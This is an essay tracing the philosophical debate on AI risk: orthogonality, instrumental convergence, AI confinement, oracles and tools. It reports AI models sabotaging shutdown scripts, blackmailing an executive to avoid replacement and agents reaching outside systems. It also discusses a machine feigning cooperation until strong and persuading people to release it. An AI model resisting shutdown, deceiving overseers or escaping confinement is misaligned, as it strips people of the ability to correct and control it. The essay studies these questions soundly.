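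AI companies now use their own systems heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote code by hand in 2021, started copying snippets from chatbots in 2023, and in 2025 started using agents that could write entire files. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The thesis is about what researchers get for that spending, which the chart doesn't measure.

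Fast progress doesn't by itself show that the thesis holds either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up. In the same model, companies that share improvements may together form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would be one alone. Hanson made a similar point in 2010, when he argued that it is the economy as a whole that improves itself.

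Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, such as finding better training algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Chalmers had drawn much the same distinction with G and H. AI might therefore get rapidly better at improving AI while its effects on everything else lagged behind.

The companies hold much of the evidence that could narrow the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

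## 2012: Bostrom on the goals of a superintelligent machine

Few of Chalmers's commentators discussed how superintelligent machines would behave. Bostrom (2012) took up that question in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that people can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence, but may still be able to predict some of its behavior.

The paper came out in May 2012 in a special issue of *Minds and Machines* on the philosophy of AI. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees in its closing note, so specialists almost certainly reviewed it before publication. Vincent Müller, the philosopher who edited the issue, later co-wrote one of the main objections to the argument.

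### The orthogonality thesis

Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Bostrom began by warning that human minds are a small cluster among all possible minds. He added that an AI could be less like us than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not. He imagined an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He thought a machine with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with human values.

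A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it wants only as a means to a final goal. The *orthogonality thesis* concerns final goals: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." "Orthogonal" here means that an agent's position on one axis doesn't fix its position on the other, so any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

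Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He chose this narrow meaning because he wanted to know what different systems would do. A machine could be powerful enough to change the world without being wise or moral by any standard.

Bostrom illustrated the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom did not need to decide whether it was, because the man could still be an excellent planner who compared surgeons, predicted their fees and made sure his operation fell on a Tuesday. The example shows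 that an agent can reason very well about how to get something that it makes no sense to want, but not that such agents are likely to exist.

A critic might reply that some beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion post, calls this the "motivating belief objection". If a more intelligent being has more true beliefs, and some of these necessarily motivate whoever holds them, then a superintelligence must have certain goals. The objection is strongest if there are moral facts, since a superintelligence would presumably discover them.

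The objection fails if Hume was right that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, a theory Chalmers had also discussed. But Bostrom gave three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The sand counter might have a desire to count strong enough to override any motivation that comes from a moral belief. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or its designers might build it so differently from a person that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

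The second way is the most useful. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that fully understanding them takes a special faculty, and Bostrom can agree, because a machine could lack that faculty and still plan superbly. The machine would need to know what people think is wrong in order to predict them, but it could know this without being motivated by it.

### Three ways to predict a superintelligence

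Bostrom suggested three ways to predict the behavior of a superintelligence, even if it could have almost any goal. First, observers might know what goal the designers intended and trust them to have built it in so that it stays fixed. Second, a machine that began as an emulation of a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

The third way of predicting a superintelligence's behavior doesn't require detailed knowledge of its final goal, because some things are useful for almost any goal. In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom called several instrumental values "convergent", meaning that attaining them would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He expected this method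 to work better for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice what would help them. But it predicts only what they will aim for, since a superintelligence might pursue those aims in ways no person would think of.

### The five convergent goals

Bostrom listed five kinds of convergent goal. The sand counter could have a reason to pursue each of them, though in some circumstances it would not.

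The first is self-preservation. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the counter has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence, because the count might not be finished without it. It has no such reason if a faster machine with the same goal is ready to take over. Bostrom thought that a software agent, which can copy itself and change bodies, might not care much whether one particular copy survives.

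Bostrom considered *goal-content integrity*, keeping one's final goals unchanged, more fundamental than survival. If the programmers propose to make the counter count shells instead, it has a reason to refuse because it judges the change by its present goal, as Omohundro had argued. It can still change its instrumental goals, for example by moving to another beach when the tide comes in.

Bostrom listed four factors that could lead an agent to change its final goals on purpose:

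- *Social signalling.* Landowners might let the counter onto their beaches only if they trust it to leave on time. It could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them inspect its code to check.
- *Social preferences.* Other agents may care what its goals are. A rich neighbour might offer to protect and count the sand forever if the machine takes up a different goal.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* Its designers might also have given it the final goal of becoming a compassionate agent.
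- *Storage costs.* Suppose that one clause of its goal applies only to sand from meteorites. Storing the clause uses computing power that could count 1,000 more grains. There is one chance in a million that the clause will ever matter, and it would then be worth 10 million grains. Its expected value is only 10 grains, so the counter should delete it.

The first two factors might matter a great deal among machines that bargain with each other. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an advanced AI might rewrite its goals to get better at promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. This would work only if other agents could observe at least part of those goals. They thought such rewriting would conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because the machine's intelligence would influence what its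 goals became. It does conflict with the claim that a goal will last however intelligent the machine gets, but Bostrom's claim was about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he had listed these exceptions himself.

The third convergent goal is cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions. Suppose a cave on either the north or the south coast holds a million uncounted grains, and the counter has time to dig on only one coast. If it guesses, it can expect to find 500,000 grains. With a map it will find them all, so the map is worth 500,000 grains. The map would be worth nothing if the counter already knew which coast to dig.

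Bostrom saw no general reason for an agent to want every kind of intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. He also mentioned the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. But an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would place a very high value on improving its intelligence, because it might then shape the whole future.

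The fourth is technological perfection, Bostrom's term for finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into what the agent values. A machine that photographs and counts a million grains a second would be useful to the grain-counting agent, unless building it took longer than counting by hand. Bostrom noted that whether a technology is an improvement depends on whose goals are used to judge it. The Luddite handloom weavers, for example, may have had good reasons to oppose the mechanised looms that made their skills obsolete.

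The last is resource acquisition. Although the counter's goal is limited, it may have reason to keep using resources after it has finished with Boracay. Bostrom gave the similar example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that it has 32, and then check again. Suppose the counter assigns a 99% probability to its first total being right, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises that probability by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009, and the gains never reach zero.

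Bostrom's argument applies only if the agent has nothing better to do and gathering resources has no drawback that matters to it. If the counter also cared slightly about saving energy, and valued the energy used in each recount as much as 0.001 percentage points of certainty, it would stop after the third. Designers could therefore limit this kind of agent by adding a small penalty to its goal, provided they add it correctly.

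Bostrom thought that a superintelligence without serious rivals could come to need very little effort to acquire more resources. It could launch one self-copying space probe, and the copies would colonise other star systems without further effort on its part. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material for computers and defences. The argument is weaker for an agent that lacks this technology or faces equally powerful competitors, and he conceded that nobody fully understood how such competition would affect convergence.

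### What Bostrom changed in Omohundro

Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering and said their underlying idea was the same as his. He dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might resist by willpower. He remarked that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals.

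The two lists also differ:

| Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement, when its benefits exceed its costs |
| Rationality | No general reason to remove every inconsistency |
| Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity, with four factors that can override it |
| Protecting the measurement of utility | Not on the list |
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
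| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition and technological perfection |

Bostrom and Omohundro disagreed about rationality. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to correct inconsistent preferences because these can make them lose resources. Bostrom discussed the similar argument that a clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs. He replied that an agent has little to lose if it never bets or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, and that fixing the inconsistency might use more resources than it would save.

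Bostrom combined the two theses to argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous. People cannot assume that it will share the values they associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or humility. They also cannot assume that a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal, such as calculating pi, will leave them alone. It may want to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. Bostrom noted that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

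Bostrom also warned against relying on a machine's good behaviour. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with people because that is currently the best way to calculate it. He wrote that if the machine later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its cooperation while weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave when strong.

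### From "possible" to "likely"

The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible, and Bostrom said in a footnote that it doesn't mean they would be easy to build. An argument about risk also depends on which machines people will probably build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then relying on it as if it showed that one is likely.

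The complaint is fair, because engineers do not pick goals or designs at random. Even if 999 of every 1,000 possible goals would be disastrous for people, the chance that a new machine would be disastrous would not necessarily be 99.9%.

A superintelligent machine could be indifferent to human welfare, but to show that this is likely, one needs a reason to think that engineers will miss their target. Yudkowsky had given one in his account of technical failure, where he explained that a machine can pass every test and still have learned the wrong rule. Bostrom gave another, suggesting that it is probably easier to build a machine that values only calculating digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand. It is less obvious if the machine learns from human writing, which contains a great deal about human welfare and very little about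 goals such as counting sand.

### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, defended the modest claim at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, published in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. He conceded that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be less efficient will not stay efficient. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use, then argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

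Armstrong's three-step defence began with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagined such an agent designing a practical machine with the same goal. Anyone who denies that an efficient machine with that goal can exist must say that even this agent would fail to design one. The example is less general than it looks, because AIXI aims to maximise the signal itself and might tamper with it, as Eurisko's rule did with its rating.

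Armstrong's second step concerned machines of human-level intelligence. Human goals already vary enormously, and he gave saints, serial killers, accountants and conceptual artists as examples. He argued that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can probably give it any of these goals. For goals beyond the human range, engineers could use the fact that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything. They could build a similar threat into a program with two parts. A simple part would measure progress towards some goal and threaten to erase the other part, which would be intelligent and do the work because it valued its survival.

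The third step was about superintelligence, where Armstrong thought the thesis was most vulnerable. He considered the possibility that all machines' goals converge on the same few as the machines become more intelligent, and replied that the builders would have goals of their own and would do everything they could to prevent this. He also imagined connecting an *oracle*, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions, to a human-level machine whose goal was to count sand. The human-level machine would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one for counting, so the pair would behave like a superintelligent sand counter. Anyone who thinks such a counter is impossible must therefore also think that people could never build an oracle or use its answers in this way.

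This last argument is the most convincing, because it needs only accurate predictions and something to act on them. A Kantian could still object that an oracle able to make such predictions would understand morality and refuse to help. Armstrong set aside the dispute about moral facts because he thought observation could not currently settle it. He admitted he had not proved the thesis for machines people could actually build. He thought its practical lesson was "mainly limited to a warning" that designers must work on a machine's goals directly.

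### Whether the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) looked for weaknesses in both theses. He considered goals that refer to themselves, a challenge from physics, the possibility of moral facts and the messiness of human motivation. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they were reason enough to treat the theory's predictions as tentative.

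Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attacked the case for danger more directly. They restated it as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accepted both, but thought that "intelligence" meant *general intelligence* in the first, the human kind but much more of it, and *instrumental intelligence* in the second, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

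Müller and Cannon then tried using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine should be able to do what people do, including thinking about its goals and sometimes revising them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the machine may not be dangerous. To become a threat, an ordinary chess program would have to realise that it needs electricity and that people might switch it off. They asked why a machine that could reason that far beyond the game would not also ask whether winning at chess matters.

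Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could ask this question but would usually keep its present goal, because that goal would be its only standard for answering.

He also described an exception in which a machine would change its goal. An AI paperclip maker, whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, meets a stronger machine whose goal is to protect ecosystems and which can read the maker's code. The stronger machine promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maker adopts its goal, and to destroy the maker and every paperclip it comes across if not. The maker changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. The case combines two of Bostrom's exceptions, because the stronger machine treats the maker differently depending on its goal and can see whether that goal has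 changed.

Müller and Cannon had also complained that, in the usual stories, a superintelligent Go player can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but never thinks that keeping promises is good. Häggström distinguished between the ability to consider a statement and the ability to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, if "good" means "likely to win more games of Go", the machine may consider the statement that keeping promises is good and correctly reject it.

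Häggström has the better argument about validity. The danger requires a machine that can make plans involving the whole world, including power stations and people, and such planning is still a way of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon didn't show that a machine able to consider a moral question would act on the answer. But they were right that people revise their goals, and a machine with goals as loosely organised as ours might do the same. A fixed final goal is an assumption about how engineers will build these machines.

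Häggström conceded that his defence was partly circular for this reason. The defence would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and was sceptical of it. Suppose someone gives it a 25% chance, thinks people would be safe if it held, and otherwise puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. The total risk is then 7.5%, which is still serious.

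Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for people. If the objective moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized, the machine might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

### Whether randomly chosen goals converge

The instrumental convergence thesis includes a step from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will probably pursue. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected to this step in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He pointed out that a billion dollars would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, a machine that wants to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources on the way.

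Gallow then tested the thesis mathematically. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, and described her desires by a function that gives every possible world a score. To represent complete ignorance of her desires, he assumed that the scores are random and independent of one another. Each score has the same average and is as likely to fall a given amount above it as below it.

On these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer any act A to an act B as she is to prefer B to A, because for every set of scores that favours A, an equally likely mirror-image set favours B. So if her only choice is between gathering resources and dancing the Macarena, she has a 50% chance of choosing either one.

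With three or more acts, or a series of choices, he found three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the scores follow a bell curve with spread σ, the spread of Sia's expected utility for an act is:

σ × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Here each *p* is the probability that the act leads to a particular world. An act with one certain result has a spread of σ, while an act with four equally likely results has a spread of σ ÷ 2, because high and low scores tend to cancel out. The certain act is more likely to have an extreme value, so it is more likely to be the best or the worst of several options.

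Sia is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so if she loses nothing by waiting, she has a 90% chance of waiting. This bias is different from self-preservation. Gallow described a game in which the safe option ends the game, while playing Russian roulette leads, if she survives, to the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

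The third bias is towards keeping her desires, as Bostrom had predicted. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her with one. All three outcomes have random scores, so there is a two-thirds probability that the best is one of the two she can get by keeping her desires.

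He found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He concluded that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but doesn't show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

The weak point is the assumption that the scores are unrelated. A sand counter gives almost the same score to a world with 1,000,000 counted grains and one with 1,000,001. Its scores follow a pattern, unlike a random set, and resources help because they lead to more of the same thing. It would be strange for engineers to build a machine whose desires matched a random set of scores. Gallow answered online critics by asking which probabilities they would use instead. This is a good question for anyone who says that "most" goals lead a machine to seek resources, since the claim means nothing without some way of weighting the goals.

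One reader suggested that improving technology makes many more later plans possible, so a randomly chosen plan would probably begin with it. Gallow replied that such plans are also less predictable, which counts against them, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

### Recent objections and tests

Thorstad, who had criticised the growth assumption behind the intelligence explosion, also challenged the use of instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines a six-premise argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. One premise is that some badly designed AI systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. For the reason Gallow gave, this premise needs more support than the observation that power is useful.

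In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, written for *Philosophical Studies*, Nate Sharadin asked what it means for something to "promote" a goal. He considered two kinds of answer from the philosophical literature and argued that neither supports the dangerous version of convergence. On the more familiar answer, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but whether it does depends on what the act is compared with. Buying a second computer helps the sand counter more than doing nothing, but less than spending the same money on boats.

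*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputed the case for goal preservation, the convergent goal for which Gallow had found the most support. A philosopher who posts online as Rhyss wrote it with Helena Ward and Jen Semler. They argued that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. The sand counter counts sand while it has that goal, and once it drops the goal, counting is no longer a means to anything it wants. It therefore never fails to pursue a goal it has.

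This argument may show that an agent whose goals drift is not being irrational. It is weaker when applied to a machine that chooses actions by their predicted results. When the programmers ask the counting machine to accept new goals, it still has its old goal, so it will refuse.

Tests of language models provide some evidence of another kind. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of the models sabotaged the shutdown script. In tests that Anthropic published the same year, models managing a fictional company's email sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. These results show that current systems can take steps that keep them running without anyone asking them to, but not that they do so because they have stable final goals and work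 out that survival would serve them. A model might instead be imitating stories about AI, or giving too much weight to the instruction to finish its task. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the shutdown test and found that the sabotage stopped when they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority. A closer test of Bostrom's thesis would give one model many different goals, vary whether staying on helped with each, and check whether the model resisted shutdown only when staying on helped.

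## 2012: the debate on confining a superintelligent machine

*Confinement*, or boxing, means restricting an AI system's contact with the outside world as a safety measure. Designers might use it when they cannot be sure of the system's goals. Vinge had argued briefly against it in 1993, and between 2010 and 2012 philosophers and AI researchers discussed it in two academic journals. Most doubted that it could make a superintelligence safe, but they disagreed about how useful it could still be.

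### A machine that nobody can use

Chalmers argued that even if designers have tried to give a machine good values, they will want to check those values before giving it free access to the world. A machine with a body would compete with people for space and energy and could injure them, so he preferred to develop early systems inside simulated worlds. In the ideal case, which he called the *leakproof singularity*, nothing could get out, and people could safely watch a whole intelligence explosion.

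Chalmers then argued that this ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". A machine is useful or interesting only if it affects people, and watching it is enough to affect them, because what they see may change what they do. So perfect isolation is possible only for a machine that nobody observes. He relied on the same idea in his 2012 answer to Prinz, where he wrote that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes.

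People would also be able to let the machine out, and would have reasons to, since many of the benefits, such as cures for diseases, might depend on giving it more access. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence able to communicate with people would find a way to persuade them to release it, and wrote that if it wanted to escape, "it almost certainly will".

The argument against perfect isolation is strong, but the step from influence to escape is weaker, because a machine could influence people without controlling them, as dead authors influence their readers. Chalmers needed the further claim that a superintelligence would understand human psychology well enough to know what would persuade people, and he pointed to some evidence about persuasion in a footnote. Yudkowsky had written on the web in 2002 about informal experiments in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk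 another into releasing it.

These experiments were weak evidence. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody else could examine what had changed a player's mind, and no player was risking a real catastrophe. At most, the experiments show that some people can be talked out of a decision they meant to keep. Still, a journal article had cited the web page in its footnote, and others followed. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) cited the same page and thanked Yudkowsky for his help. "AI-Box", a term from the experiments, became a keyword of another journal article, *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), by the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

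Chalmers still recommended imperfect isolation for early systems, which would be less able to escape it, and thought it almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. In the seven maxims that sum up his advice, confinement comes last, after values and going slowly. A simulated world would also limit a machine's speed and so slow any intelligence explosion inside it. He thought this might be a good thing, because people would have longer to study the early systems and could leave them in isolation if they disliked what they saw. But he warned that switching off a world of conscious machines would be "a form of genocide", and suggested running it more slowly instead.

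This plan works only if a machine's behaviour in confinement is good evidence of how it would behave outside. Bostrom's warning about machines that cooperate while weak applies here, because a machine that wants to be released has a reason to seem harmless. Observation is most informative when the machine does not know it is being watched, or is not clever enough to pretend. One of these conditions may hold for an early system, but it is hard to be confident that either holds for a machine more intelligent than its observers.

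In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues tried to prove from the theory of computation that total containment is impossible. They argued that strict containment would require people to simulate a program that might be able to run any other program, on input as complex as the state of the world.

A simplified version of this kind of argument starts by assuming that a checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would ever harm people. For any harmless program P, one could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P finishes. The checker's result for the new program would show whether P ever finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

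The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about *every* program. A cautious engineer could use a more limited checker and refuse to run anything it could not approve. This would exclude many safe and useful programs. It might exclude every superintelligent program, but the theorem does not prove that. The practical difficulty is closer to the one Chalmers described, since people want to use the machines that are hardest to check.

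### Whether to release a machine that seems safe

Yampolskiy accepted that existing ideas about confinement had shortcomings and proposed a more secure protocol. In his abstract, he claims only that the protocol "might delay" the harm from a singularity while people benefit from the superintelligence.

If confinement has a 10% chance of failing each year, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Cutting the annual risk to 1% raises that chance to about 90%, but confinement will still probably fail within 70 years. Better confinement is therefore valuable mainly because it gives people time for other work, such as learning how to give machines good values.

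Chalmers called the article excellent and was especially interested in its link to the *confinement problem*, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the confidential information a customer gives it. His work gives the AI debate an established precedent in computer security. But he wanted to stop the program from communicating with anyone except the customer, whereas what a superintelligence tells the customer may be the main danger.

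According to Chalmers, Yampolskiy held that people should never release such a machine, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, so it would presumably be better if the first one was benign. In 2010 he had warned that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints.

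Suppose a confined machine still has a 10% chance of being dangerous after testing. If its owners keep it confined, there is a 50% chance that somebody else will release a less carefully tested machine, which would have a 40% chance of being dangerous. Confinement then carries a 20% risk of disaster, against 10% for release. If the chance of a release elsewhere is only 20%, confinement carries an 8% risk and is the better choice.

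The example assumes that the confinement holds and that a benign machine, once released, would protect people from later machines. Chalmers did not argue for the second assumption, and his reply is much weaker without it. But he was right that confining one machine does not confine the others. A rule against ever releasing one has to bind every developer, so it is as much a political problem as a computer security problem.

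According to Awret, Francis Heylighen objected that an AI confined to a virtual environment would be much less capable, and that nobody could successfully simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years. If so, people would have to choose between a safe machine and a capable one. Chalmers writes that Heylighen also suggested that values need a rich environment and that machines without values might stop improving. Chalmers answered that this is not a concern for an AI that has a rich environment.

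The answer meets the objection, but it makes isolation harder, since a machine is likely to learn more about its makers from a richer environment. Since 2012, developers have built very capable language models without bodies, which counts against Heylighen's emphasis on the senses. They did so by training the models on enormous amounts of human writing, so these systems are far from isolated in Chalmers's sense.

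### Machines that only answer questions

An oracle AI is a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Bostrom came up with the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry. Chalmers had mentioned such a machine in 2010 as a possible first step, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in detail in their 2012 paper.

*Thinking inside the box* started from the premise that making a superintelligence's goals safe had proved "considerably harder than expected". It considered whether allowing the machine to do less would avoid some of the difficulty, and assessed several ways of controlling it. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Oxford's online record classes the article as peer-reviewed and dates its acceptance to 24 May 2012.

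An oracle's answer can do harm even if it is true. Suppose a government asks an oracle whether a struggling bank will survive the month, and publishes the reply. If the oracle predicts a collapse, frightened customers withdraw their money and the bank collapses. If it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would be accurate, so an oracle whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one, and it might prefer the collapse if that was slightly easier to predict. Goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources, could also influence its answers.

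In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) added that people might fall into traps, give in to manipulation, or become dependent on the machine. He called oracles "not particularly safe" but also "strictly safer than general AIs", a stronger claim than the "might be safer" of 2012.

The bolder claim is plausible as a comparison of the same machine with and without the restriction, because the restricted machine has fewer ways to do harm. It is weaker as a prediction of what will happen if people build oracles, because they might build one sooner than they would dare to build an unrestricted machine, or follow its advice less carefully. Armstrong's own argument about connecting an oracle to a sand-counting machine also shows how easily someone could turn its answers into actions.

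### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, the co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this literature had missed a safer kind of machine. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which he posted on the LessWrong forum on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. One of his objections was to the oracle paper, which *Minds and Machines* accepted thirteen days later.

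Karnofsky distinguished a *tool* from an *agent*. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide.

He thought a highly intelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because it would have no reason to deceive anyone. It might even help people work out how to build Friendly AI. In his view, the oracle paper assumed that a question-answering machine must be a confined agent whose goals its makers had to hold in check. A tool would have no such goals and so would not need to be confined. He similarly objected that Omohundro's definition of an AI already included having goals.

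Karnofsky also answered several objections he expected. One was that a tool would have to act to gather data, but he said it could work with the data it had and recommend that people collect more. Another was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He doubted that anyone so reckless would use a theory of Friendly AI, and concluded that the world would need security measures against such people.

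Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and thought the argument about tools was wrong, but conceded that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread about the proposal, includes Yudkowsky's earlier argument that even a machine built only to answer questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software works well enough without such goals.

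Yudkowsky replied at length within a few months. He argued that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into a safe program. A planner for general problems cannot examine every possible plan the way a simple route-finder might, so it needs powerful search methods. It may also need to do original research and write new programs. Its suggestions will depend on those methods as well as on what the user asked for.

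Yudkowsky also thought that explaining a plan was harder than Karnofsky supposed. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check that it would work. Programmers could tell the machine to choose plans that users understand, but they would then have to define understanding. A machine that scores explanations by what people come to believe is already choosing its words for their effect on people, so the programmers would again have to specify a goal correctly. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He argued only that tools were not an obvious solution, not that they were a bad idea.

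He had the better argument about superhuman plans, because a person's approval offers little protection if the person cannot judge the plan. But Karnofsky was right that several of the published papers relied on the assumption that an advanced AI would pursue goals in the world, and that this assumption needed a defence.

Yudkowsky and a participant in the forum thread both observed that much software already acts without human approval. Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders, and a car's stability control works without the driver's permission. Language models, developed later, were close to tools in that they could answer questions without anyone writing an explicit goal into them. Developers made them into agents by connecting them to other software that carries out their suggestions. By then Karnofsky had become more worried about AI in general.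 In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He changed his view as he got to know researchers in the field.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had reached outside organisations' computer systems during testing. Chalmers had expected isolation to work best on early systems, and these agents were far from superintelligent, so developers cannot assume that confinement will work even on less capable systems.

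## 2011 to 2013: the Singularity Institute debates academic publishing

University researchers wrote most of the journal articles on intelligence explosions, machine goals and confinement published from 2010 to 2012, although many of the ideas had first appeared in the Singularity Institute's web documents. In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who did not yet work at the institute, pointed out on the LessWrong forum that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals after about ten years. He also explained how it could get some. By December he was its executive director, and he explained in a video why the institute would not put much effort into publishing in such journals.

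### The case for journals

Muehlhauser estimated that he had read 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave ethically. He thought this literature had not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001 on the most important questions. He attributed this partly to the institute, which had never presented its ideas in the field's language and journals.

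He expected several benefits from doing so. Donors who knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article would take the institute more seriously, and it would look less like a cult. Its staff could answer a common question, such as why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, with one short paper instead of dozens of linked blog posts. Able researchers elsewhere might start working on the problems. Outsiders would also criticise the arguments, sometimes correctly.

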